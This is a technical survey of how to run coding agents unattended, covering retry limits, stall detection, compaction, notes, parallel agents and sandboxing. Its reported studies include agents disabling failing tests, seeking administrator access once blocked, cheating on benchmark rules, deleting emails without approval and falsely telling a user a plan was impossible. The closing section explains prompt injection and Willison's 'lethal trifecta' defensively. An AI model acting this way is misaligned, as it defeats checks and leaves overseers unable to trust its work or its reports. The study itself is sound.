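| p = 0.2, 5 attempts | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| p = 0.2, 20 attempts | 71% | 29% | under 1% |
| p = 0.02, 5 attempts | 8% | 39% | 53% |
| p = 0.02, 20 attempts | 16% | 76% | 8% |

On the harder task, raising the cap from 5 to 20 attempts increases the share of runs that deliver correct work by 8 percentage points and the share that deliver wrong work by 37 or 38 points. Most runs that would have been reported as out of budget are instead reported as successes, with wrong work. If the loop kept the cap of five but submitted its last attempt whenever the budget ran out, 92% of runs would deliver wrong work, because every attempt that fails this check is wrong.

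Whether to try at all depends on how much harm a wrong change does. Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and a wrong change is accepted with probability *f*. If a right change is worth one unit and an accepted wrong change does *c* units of harm, each attempt is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*fc* on average, before the cost of running it. With *f* = 0.1, trying is worthwhile if *c* is below 2.5 when *p* = 0.2, or below about 0.2 when *p* = 0.02.

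### Why a late pass deserves less trust

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right, regardless of earlier attempts, and that the check's mistakes are independent across attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general formula that also allows correct work to fail the check, but it still treats attempts at the same task as independent. Coding agents' attempts often aren't. A useful error message can improve the next attempt, although the gains from repeated repair tend to shrink. An agent may also submit the same mistake again, and a deterministic test will return the same result, so twenty attempts may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

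Tasks also differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Using the model's success rate for each problem instead gives 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

A series of failures is evidence that a task is hard. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right on half of a team's tasks and a 2% chance on the other half, and the check passes 10% of wrong work. A change that passes on the first attempt has a 55% chance of being right. One that passes only after ten failures has a 30% chance, because about 88% of the tasks that last that long are hard ones. A pull request should state how many attempts it took, so that reviewers know when to look more carefully.

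Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They generated 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem, accepted the first that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was right. As they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the accepted solutions was wrong, because solutions to the easy problems had already been accepted and the harder problems remained. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free, and when the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

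These results come from older models solving short problems without feedback between attempts. For some models, the share of wrong solutions rose slowly enough to make a much higher cap worthwhile. Five is therefore not a general limit, but the reason for having a limit applies whenever a check passes some wrong work.

A stronger model raises *p*, but its mistakes may be harder to detect. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's ordinary tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues still found that accepted work from strong models was more reliable than accepted work from weak ones. Both findings can hold because strong models make fewer mistakes. By the formula, if a model is right 90% of the time and the check passes 31% of its wrong work, only about 3% of the accepted work is wrong. But a team that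 changes models can't assume the check's error rate will stay the same.

### Carrying on after the work is right

Agents also tend to keep working after they have succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested five models on real repair tasks. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In the main comparisons, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically reached a correct version at step 9 and worked for another ten steps.

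Agents spent most of the extra steps running tests and reading code. Some of this was reasonable, because they couldn't see the hidden tests and needed their own evidence that the code worked. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted wrong code.

A harness can avoid this loss by running the deciding check after each commit and keeping the first version that passes. This works well if the check is strict, but every new version gives wrong work another chance to pass a weak check.

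### Faults that no amount of effort will fix

Sometimes an agent can't finish because something outside the code is broken. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted twelve kinds of fault in 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. Six kinds, such as a read-only file system, needed outside help. Three prevented testing but still allowed useful edits, two cleared if the agent tried again, and in one the reported bug didn't exist. Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, producing 19,371 runs.

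The researchers used a program to find the step at which each agent had enough evidence to know that it needed help. When the source folder was write-protected, for example, the agent had enough evidence once it had tried an edit, been refused by the system, and found that another user owned the files.

When the fault needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept trying to write to a protected folder, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and ran out of steps. All the unsafe requests detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

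Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help and instructions for using it. These are the results for the six faults that needed help.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so the improvement came from the clearer exit, the instructions, or both. The improvement also varied by model. The share of Kimi K2.5 runs that used all 80 steps fell by 73 percentage points, while Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 20% of runs.

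The two temporary faults tested whether agents would ask for help too soon. In roughly 1,600 runs, agents with the tool made this mistake only ten times, handing over an empty patch when another try would have worked. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the ten, so a team should test its own model for this.

A monitor added for Qwen3-Coder-30B looked for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, then reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible. On 102 new tasks, the agent asked for help in 43% of runs with such faults, up from 16% without the monitor. A script repaired the fault after each valid request, and the share of runs that ended in a working repair rose from 8% to 22%. The success rate on tasks without faults barely changed.

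### What to put in a handover

A request for help is useful only if the person receiving it can act without rereading the whole run. Chen and colleagues had a model judge rate 3,149 requests, and it rated 74% as containing enough information. Nearly all the requests identified the fault and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. The harness should therefore explicitly prompt the agent to report its progress. A handover from the nightly job might look like this.

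```
BLOCKED after attempt 2 of 8
Fault:         cannot edit src/payments: root owns it, chmod refused
Done so far:   found the cause; saved a draft fix as payments.patch
Not verified:  the fix has never run against the tests
Help needed:   give the agent's account write access to src/payments
Resume when:   a trial write to src/payments succeeds
```

The last line lets the harness check for itself whether it can restart the job.

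### Telling a stalled job from a slow one

The simplest way to detect a stalled job is to look for repetition. The harness used in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* reminds the agent after five identical tool calls in a row, but any difference in the arguments resets the count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also checking whether the same error appears in several successive attempts, or whether a measure such as the test pass rate has stopped improving.

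Repetition alone is a poor reason to end a run. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 runs on SWE-bench tasks. The ten failures made up 17% of the runs but 32% of the cost, so stopping them early would have saved a lot. But 36 of the 50 successful runs also repeated an earlier error, so a rule that stopped at the first repetition would have ended those runs too.

Li and colleagues therefore intervene in stages. Their controller checks for repeated errors, many errors close together, or a run much longer than earlier successful runs on the same project. If it finds any of these, a model judge reviews the recent actions. If the judge finds with high confidence that the agent is stuck, the controller first tells the agent to try another approach. It ends the run only if the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck. A separate limit ends very long runs that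 show clear signs of stalling, regardless of the judge's verdict. Together with two other cost-saving measures, this reduced average costs by 18% to 31% with about the same success rate.

A harness can also do this without a model judge. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes fixed rules that respond when an agent repeats a failing command or keeps rereading files without editing anything. The rules were part of a package of changes that also shortened old tool output. With a small context window, the package raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, but this result doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

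For a loop with a measurable goal, the best sign of progress is the check's result, such as the number of failing tests. The harness should compare each attempt with the best earlier one. If it only looks for changes in the code, an agent that keeps making and undoing the same edit will seem to be making progress. A developer should allow more than one poor attempt before the loop stops, because the number of failing tests can rise even when the code has improved. For example, fixing a crash can let the suite reach tests it had never run.

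### Enforcing a budget and announcing it

Telling an agent its budget might help it plan. To test this, Nabi and colleagues separated the effect of enforcing a limit from the effect of mentioning it. Their main comparison used 136 short Python programs with known bugs and four runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B on each program under each condition. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. One group of runs included a placebo sentence of similar length, which said that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

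| Sentence in the prompt | Limit enforced | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the limit lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved task by more than 90%. Announcing the limit seemed to help compared with saying nothing, but the placebo helped slightly more. The announcement did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. A running countdown of the remaining tokens didn't help either.

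A developer should therefore rely on the harness to enforce the limit. It is still unclear whether announcing the limit would help on larger jobs, because the tasks tested were single functions, the model was small by current standards, and the limit left almost no room for planning. On a large codebase, an agent that knew its budget might read fewer files or save its notes before time ran out.

### Limits that hold when loops are joined

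A limit works only if the harness applies it at the right moment. After each attempt, the nightly job checks whether it has spent $20, so one very long attempt could cost far more. *Bounded Loops* describes a harness that can also stop the agent in the middle of an attempt. The harness reserves part of the declared time limit for writing a handover. A check that has already started may run past the limit, because stopping it would leave no verdict.

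When one loop runs inside another, their limits multiply. Suppose the nightly job allows eight attempts, with three rounds of review per attempt and 80 steps per round. The job could then take 8 × 3 × 80 = 1,920 steps, although none of the individual limits looks high. Macedo recommends setting a limit for the nested loops as a whole and forbidding an inner loop from starting the loop that called it.

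Sending work back to an earlier stage has a similar effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if stage *v* allows *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole job allows *R* rounds of sending work back, the total is at most:

(R + 1) × (sum of mᵥ over all stages)

A job with four stages, five attempts per stage and two such rounds after the first pass could therefore take up to 60 attempts. The proof requires a single count of rounds for the whole job, which never resets. If each stage had its own count and every restart reset it, two stages could send work back to each other forever.

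The proof shows only that the job will stop, provided each call to the agent and each check eventually ends and no stage is waiting for a person. The job may still achieve nothing. One of the researchers' own loops stopped as the proof predicts, but it used all its attempts in every run because the agent was returning empty output.

They also prove that a job can report success only if a check outside the agent's control has passed every stage. But the checks themselves can be wrong. When the researchers tested their own catalogue, they found 47 checks that could pass defective work. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 planted defects, but they missed a new kind of defect 23.3% of the time. At that rate, for a task with p = 0.2, the share of accepted work that is correct would fall from 71% to 52%.

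The proofs also do not verify the software itself. The researchers found six limits that they had declared but their system did not enforce. A developer should test a limit by running a job that ought to hit it.

### What cost per accepted change can hide

Macedo's measure, cost per accepted change, includes the cost of failed runs, which total spending or the price of a single run can hide. Macedo expects a healthy loop to keep this cost low and either steady or falling. However, using a worse check can also lower it.

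Here are two loops that use the same agent. Each attempt costs $1 and has a 20% chance of being right.

| | Strict check | Lax check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work that passes | 10% | 50% |
| Attempts per accepted change | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Cost per accepted change | $3.57 | $1.67 |
| Accepted changes that are right | 71% | 33% |
| Cost per right change | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The loop with the lax check looks less than half as expensive, but it costs the same per correct change and delivers two wrong changes with each one. A team should therefore count only changes that remain in use for some time, or inspect a sample and adjust the figure. It should also include the cost of model judges and people's time.

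Even an accurate average of tokens per solved task doesn't show whether a larger budget is worthwhile. In the trial by Nabi and colleagues, the limited loop used 1,179 tokens per solved task and the unlimited one used 13,720. Over 1,000 such tasks, the unlimited loop would use about 9.5 million more tokens and solve 200 more tasks. Each additional solved task would take roughly 47,000 tokens, which cost 47 cents at $10 per million. If a developer would otherwise have to fix those 200 bugs by hand, the unlimited loop is clearly the better choice, despite its much higher average.

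### Set the limits before the loop starts

Before starting a loop, a developer should define its end states, its test for progress, a way for the agent to ask for help, and harness-enforced limits on attempts and total spending. The loop should count as successful only if the deciding check passes. The limit on attempts should be lower when the check is weak, the task is hard or a wrong change would do serious damage.

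Without these limits, a developer risks a runaway loop, which keeps spending money on a task it can't complete, though the developer can at least see the problem in the bill. If the check is weak, the loop may instead stop at a wrong change that happened to pass, and the record will show a success after many attempts.

We don't know how many attempts current agents should get on real projects, because the retry calculation treats attempts as independent and the experiments on retrying used short problems. Researchers could let agents make many attempts at real repairs, run held-out tests on every version that passes the visible ones, and record how often late passes are correct. A team could set its limit by cost alone if late passes proved as reliable as early ones, but it should stop earlier or have a person read every late pass if they proved much less reliable.

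## How should long work be divided and remembered?

When a job runs out of budget with useful work unfinished, the same session could resume later, a new session could take over from notes, or several agents could split the remaining work. The choice affects what information each agent has when it makes its next edit.

### Three ways to continue

| Method | What the agent can still use | What it may lose |
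|---|---|---|
| One long session | Every earlier message and tool result | Nothing until the context window is full, though the model may use a long history badly |
| Compaction | A summary, and often the latest messages | Whatever the summary leaves out, including the reasons for decisions |
| Context reset | Files and anything else left on the machine | Everything that nobody wrote down |

Suppose the agent in the nightly job rules out a network fault as the cause of a failing payment test. In one long session, it can still see the evidence. A summary may keep the conclusion but drop the evidence. After a reset, the agent will have neither unless they are in the notes.

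A session that never removes old material eventually fails. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* ran four models on SWE-bench Verified without shortening the history, and 79% of the runs overflowed a 32,000-token context window. Shortening the history raised the average success rate by 35.7 percentage points at that size, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window, where few runs overflowed.

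### How well models use a long context

A model may also use a long text poorly even when it fits in the window. The classic evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023). As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarizes the study, the researchers placed a document containing the answer to a question at different points among irrelevant ones. Models did best when that document was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

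*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar weakness with code. On LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark, nine models became substantially worse at understanding code when it exceeded 32,000 tokens, although their advertised context windows held 128,000 to a million.

Newer models seem less sensitive to context length, at least within a moderate range. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents compact their history at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, each scored about the same at every point. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex, on a benchmark of reproducing research papers, scored 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The study didn't test compaction above 380,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether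 the newer models work well when their windows are nearly full.

Long jobs may be hard because their steps depend on one another, and not only because the text is long. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on business decisions rather than code and found that success fell as the number of dependent steps rose. Compressing the context made the decline steeper. If the same is true of coding, shortening the history won't be enough for a job in which each step relies on many earlier ones, and checking the work at intermediate points would help more.

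### What compaction drops

Salle and colleagues also examined which instructions survived compaction. On ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The task has three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The harness's instructions called for summaries that kept the user's constraints, but on average the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth dropped about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain when the cheating started.

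The pattern was similar in 44 real sessions between developers and agents. According to a model judge, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

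Losing such an instruction can have serious effects. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was cleaning up an email inbox and had to ask before deleting anything. It never broke this rule before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions (30%). In 28 of them, the summary had omitted the rule. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each summary builds on the previous one. Repeated compaction therefore makes a lost instruction harder to recover.

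An agent can also lose its plan. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent investigated why text copied from a terminal contained stray spaces and line breaks. The agent found a way to clean the text during copying and decided to build it. Compaction happened before it wrote any of the code, and afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original idea was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before compaction, changing only what happened to the history.

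| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| The researchers' tool, which keeps all of the agent's visible messages in order | 24 of 35 |
| Ordinary summary by the model | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, a tool that keeps a shortened digest | 12 of 35 |

The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarising model never received. But the researchers' tool still did better than the alternatives when they removed its access to that reasoning (40 of 70 runs), so the agent's ordinary messages and actions must have contained some of the plan. The researchers tested their own tool on one session, which they chose because it had gone wrong. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had the results scored blind, so the comparison is reasonably good evidence for this case, but it can't show how often compaction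 makes other sessions go wrong.

A harness can often delay summarising by hiding old tool output, such as the contents of files the agent read an hour ago. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that hiding old output halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and that agents solved about as many SWE-bench Verified tasks this way as they did with summaries. In the harness-design study, hiding old output first and summarising only if necessary was the cheapest method in seven of eight comparisons.

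In that study, saving the full history for later retrieval didn't improve success, and most models almost never retrieved anything. Salle and colleagues also found no benefit from saving the history to a file. The harness should therefore put essential rules back into the context after every compaction instead of relying on the agent to look them up.

### When a fresh session helps

Huntley resets the context on every pass, while Anthropic dropped resets after a newer model stopped showing context anxiety. On EdgeBench, the average benefit of resetting was small. A more detailed experiment suggests resets help most when a session is stuck on one part of the work.

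*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared resuming a long session, with compaction, against clearing the context every three hours. Both approaches started from code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, by which time the code was improving slowly. Across three ProgramBench tasks and two models, the sessions with cleared context were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons but finished clearly ahead in only one.

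That case involved a program for viewing differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. Six hours later, it still passed only the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried many different options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

A reset also loses progress that isn't in the code. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested this with a task that depended on a database outside the repository. When the next agent received only the code changes, it failed all five runs. With a complete copy of the machine, it succeeded in four of five. The researchers designed the task to expose this problem, and a full copy added little where the useful progress was already in the repository. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping a script that rebuilds the database and installs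 any missing packages.

Staying in one session indefinitely may not be possible. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a session that twice became too large to continue, even with compaction. Each time, the user restored a much earlier copy.

### Why studies of instruction files disagree

Many projects give every new session an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe the project's layout, test commands and coding conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, but the findings of two studies from early 2026 seem to conflict on its value.

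*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 tasks. Context files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, but they also raised average costs by 6% to 42%, depending on the model. Neither change in success rate was statistically significant.

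In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one agent on 124 tasks with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 29% less time and produced 17% fewer output tokens.

| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the agent solve the task? | Does the agent finish sooner? |
| Correctness | Decided by tests | Not tested; 50 results inspected for obvious failures |
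| Task size | An average of 119 edited lines in the new benchmark | At most 100 lines in five files |
| Instruction files | Written by models or developers | Existing files, selected for useful content |
| Cost measure | Total price | Time and tokens |

Both results may be right, because a file can make an agent faster without making it succeed more often. Output tokens are a small share of the tokens an agent uses, and median total use in the second study rose by 1%, so that study doesn't show that the typical task became cheaper. Both studies included Codex with closely related versions of GPT-5.2, so differences in tasks and measurements probably explain more of the disagreement than the choice of agent does.

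The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested generally followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the higher cost. Repository overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) gives an example of advice that may save time. One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average run fell from 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covered only five tasks, and the time saving was not statistically significant. Across 17 tasks, the files had no detectable effect on correctness, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually made a design or coding mistake that the file could not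 have prevented.

An instruction file is therefore most useful for facts and rules that the agent can't easily find, such as which commands are slow or which folders are forbidden. OpenAI's short map of its documents fits this advice better than a long description of every directory.

### Why notes need editing

Instruction files change slowly, but a loop adds notes on every run, and its later work can make those notes wrong. *StateTape* (2026) observes that when a coding agent edits a project, it changes what its earlier evidence means. For example, a note might correctly record that the payment timeout is in `client.py`. If the agent later moves the setting to another file, future sessions that rely on the note will look in the wrong file.

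A mistaken conclusion in the notes can do more harm. If the agent in the terminal project had recorded that its original idea was impossible, later sessions might never have tried it. Notes can also spread test-gaming tricks from one session to another. These are reasons to edit notes, but they aren't evidence of how much editing improves results.

*StateHarness* (2026) separates a short working brief from the complete record. The brief holds the current problem and hypothesis, guidance for the next actions, recent events and any warnings. Fixed rules keep the brief up to date, and older material stays in the record. Models rarely retrieve old material unprompted, so anything the next session must know belongs in the brief.

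A good note also shows which statements came from software and which are the agent's opinion. The handover format in *Handoff Debt* (2026) does this by recording changed files and test results separately from the previous agent's explanation. For the nightly job, a note along these lines might read:

```
RULES (written by a person; copy unchanged)
  Do not edit tests. Do not touch src/billing.

RECORDED BY THE HARNESS at commit 4f2a9c
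  Changed:     src/payments/client.py
  Last check:  2 of 840 tests fail: refund_retry, refund_timeout
  Elsewhere:   scripts/seed.sh rebuilds the test database

AGENT'S ACCOUNT (check before relying on it)
  Ruled out:   network fault, because both tests also fail offline
  Unsure:      whether the bank's retry limit covers refunds
  Next:        log the number of retries in refund_retry
```

The commit number identifies the version of the code that the note describes. The reason beside "ruled out" lets the next session reopen the question if the facts change. When the tests pass, the harness can archive the agent's account and keep only the rules and any lessons that future jobs will need.

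### Sharing the work between agents

Several agents can work at once, each with its own context window, but that window may not include what the others are changing. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes two problems this can cause. If two agents edit the same part of a file, the version-control system reports a conflict. If one agent renames a data field while the other writes code that uses the old name, their changes may merge without warning and leave the program broken.

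*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) addresses these problems with practices that human teams already use. A manager agent first works out which parts of the project depend on others. In an invoicing program, for example, one agent must define the invoice format before others can write the tax calculation and the printed page. The manager can assign a part only when everything it depends on is in the main version.

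Each agent that writes code then works in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree, so it can't overwrite another agent's unfinished edits. It runs the relevant tests and submits its work, and the manager merges the result. If there is a conflict, the agent whose change caused it must update its copy and resolve it. Every other agent then starts its next task from the combined version.

Geng and Neubig compared this system with a single agent on PaperBench, where the task is to write the code behind a research paper, and Commit0, where the task is to write a Python library. The system used two coding agents on PaperBench and four on Commit0.

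| Test and model | One agent | Team | Team's cost, relative to one agent | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0× | 30 to 35 minutes |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4× | 42 to 51 minutes |
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3× | 12 to 26 minutes |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8× | 13 to 32 minutes |

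The large gains that Geng and Neubig emphasise come from MiniMax, the weaker model. Claude gained about six points. The teams took longer than the single agent in every case, partly because the manager had to merge changes one at a time. Doubling the single agent's step limit helped little or not at all, so the extra spending alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but the study didn't compare the systems at equal cost.

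The agents did worse without separate copies. When they shared one folder and were told to stay out of each other's files, Claude scored 55.5% on PaperBench, lower than one agent working alone. On Commit0, the shared-folder setup scored 56.1%, between the single agent and the full system.

More agents weren't always better. On Commit0, eight coding agents did worse than four. The manager's choices also had a large effect. In one library project, the single agent passed 17% of the tests. A team passed 34% when its manager assigned a file that much of the project depended on, while another team passed only 9% when its manager never assigned that file.

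### What parallel agents add with newer models

Parallel agents can produce large programs. In an early 2026 Anthropic project that Lyu and colleagues mention, 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a bootable Linux kernel. But the project doesn't show whether one agent would have done as well or cost less. Compilers are also unusually easy to check against existing ones.

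Lyu and colleagues made that comparison on randomly chosen tasks. In their multi-agent setup, a main agent could start helpers whenever they seemed useful, and it did so in every run. In NL2Repo, the task is to build a Python library from a written description.

| Test and model | One agent | With helpers | Cost, relative to one agent | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8× | 27 to 19 minutes |
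| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2× | 39 to 40 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6× | 61 to 52 minutes |

At equal cost, a single agent did as well as or better than an agent with helpers. The gains from adding helpers are also uncertain, since two GPT-5.6 runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 came from a single task. Cheaper helpers lowered the score below a single agent's on both benchmarks.

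Helpers gave the team an early advantage on NL2Repo, where tests check each module separately. After five minutes, the team had passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for the single agent. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so the team's modules passed no tests until the main agent had connected them.

On hard ProgramBench tasks, helpers raised GPT-5.6's score by 8.8 points, mostly because a single agent stopped checking its work too soon. A one-sentence instruction to thoroughly try out the original program raised the single agent's score by 6.7 points and increased the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for helpers. The instruction made little difference to newer models. By GPT-6.1, the single agent worked longer without being told to, and the gain from helpers had fallen to 2.8 points.

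Teams of agents sometimes kept an advantage in very long runs, which cost about $500 each with GPT-5.6. On the program for viewing file differences, a single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote more modular code and scored higher at equal cost. On a compiler task, the single agent scored higher. When the researchers gave existing code to a new team or to a series of fresh single-agent sessions, the results were similar at equal cost, so some of the benefit of helpers seems to come from their fresh contexts.

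Giving agents separate roles doesn't necessarily help with smaller jobs. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents matched and sometimes beat multi-agent systems at code review.

### How often parallel changes collide

Visible conflicts are fairly common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time, and 119 of the 601 pairs written by the same coding agent (20%) conflicted. The researchers did not choose the pairs to be representative, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary projects.

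Hidden conflicts, in which changes pass tests separately but fail once combined, are harder to count. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) reports only one in 834 runs based on real pairs of merged pull requests, but reports them in 97% of runs on tasks built to provoke them. The real pull requests had already been reviewed, and developers may have fixed such problems during review. The rate for agents working in parallel without review could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

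A message describing the other agent's completed change rescued 82% of the runs. Messages about future work seem less dependable, because a plan may change before the other agents finish. *CooperBench* (2026) describes agents that shared their plans and still produced work that couldn't be merged. Others wrote the same feature twice, didn't do what they had promised or left questions unanswered.

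### Divide the work where a test can check it

A task should be small enough to complete in one session and should end with a check and a commit. The developer should split a larger task at a point where a test can show whether the first part works. The next session then needs a short, current note with the standing rules, the latest test result, any state outside the repository, and the reasons for rejecting earlier ideas. A session can continue while it is making progress, but a reset is worth considering if it has stalled on the same detail.

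One agent should be the default. Using several agents in parallel is worth trying when the parts have fixed interfaces and separate tests, and when saving time or gaining a few points justifies several times the cost. Each agent needs its own working copy, and the harness must run the check that decides whether the work is accepted on the combined version.

Without good notes, an agent running in a loop repeats failed ideas, breaks earlier rules or abandons a sound plan. Uncontrolled merging leaves the developer with parts that pass tests individually but fail when combined.

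It is unclear whether a team of current agents is better than one agent that starts afresh with well-edited notes. Researchers could test this by giving both the same budget for several days of work on existing codebases, including some jobs that divide neatly and some that don't. They would run held-out tests on the combined code and count how often the agents broke instructions or repeated mistakes. If the single agent matched the team on both kinds of job, developers would have little reason to use parallel agents except for speed.

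## What should an unattended agent be allowed to do?

A harness can discard a bad edit, but it can't always restore a customer database the agent has deleted, and it can never take back a password the agent has sent to a stranger.

Coding agents usually run commands with the same access as the person who started them. In 2025, Claude Code asked by default for approval of almost every command (Willison, 2025, *Designing agentic loops*). Approving each command is tedious and prevents the agent from working through many attempts alone. The nightly repair job would stop at its first command and wait until morning. Developers can instead approve everything in advance, which Willison calls "YOLO mode". The agent then gets much more done, but one mistaken command can damage anything the developer has access to.

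### Willison's precautions

Willison lists three dangers of running an agent this way. The agent may delete or damage something valuable, an attacker may use it to steal code or secrets, or an attacker may use the machine to attack other systems. He advises limiting the damage through the agent's environment and its credentials (the passwords and keys that let a program use other services), so that nobody has to decide about each command.

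| Precaution | Reason |
|---|---|
| Run the agent in a sandbox (an environment with restricted access) or on someone else's computer | A bad command can damage only what is in that environment |
| Allow connections only to trusted hosts | The agent can't send code or secrets to an unknown server |
| Supply credentials only for test systems | A mistake or a stolen key doesn't affect customers |
| Cap what each credential can spend | The largest possible bill is known in advance |

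To let Claude Code find out why an application on the hosting service Fly.io was slow to start, Willison created a separate Fly.io organisation with a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only there. The agent could then deploy as many versions as it needed.

Sandboxes can be awkward to use. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some sandboxes stopped test suites and builds from running. The harness then kept offering to rerun commands outside the sandbox, and users eventually turned it off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so the agent should work on a disposable copy of the project.

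### When the agent takes text as an instruction

A language model receives both its user's request and any material it reads in the form of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, bug report or software package that the agent will read.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker's text could then direct the agent to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no attacker's instructions to follow, or no way to send the data out.

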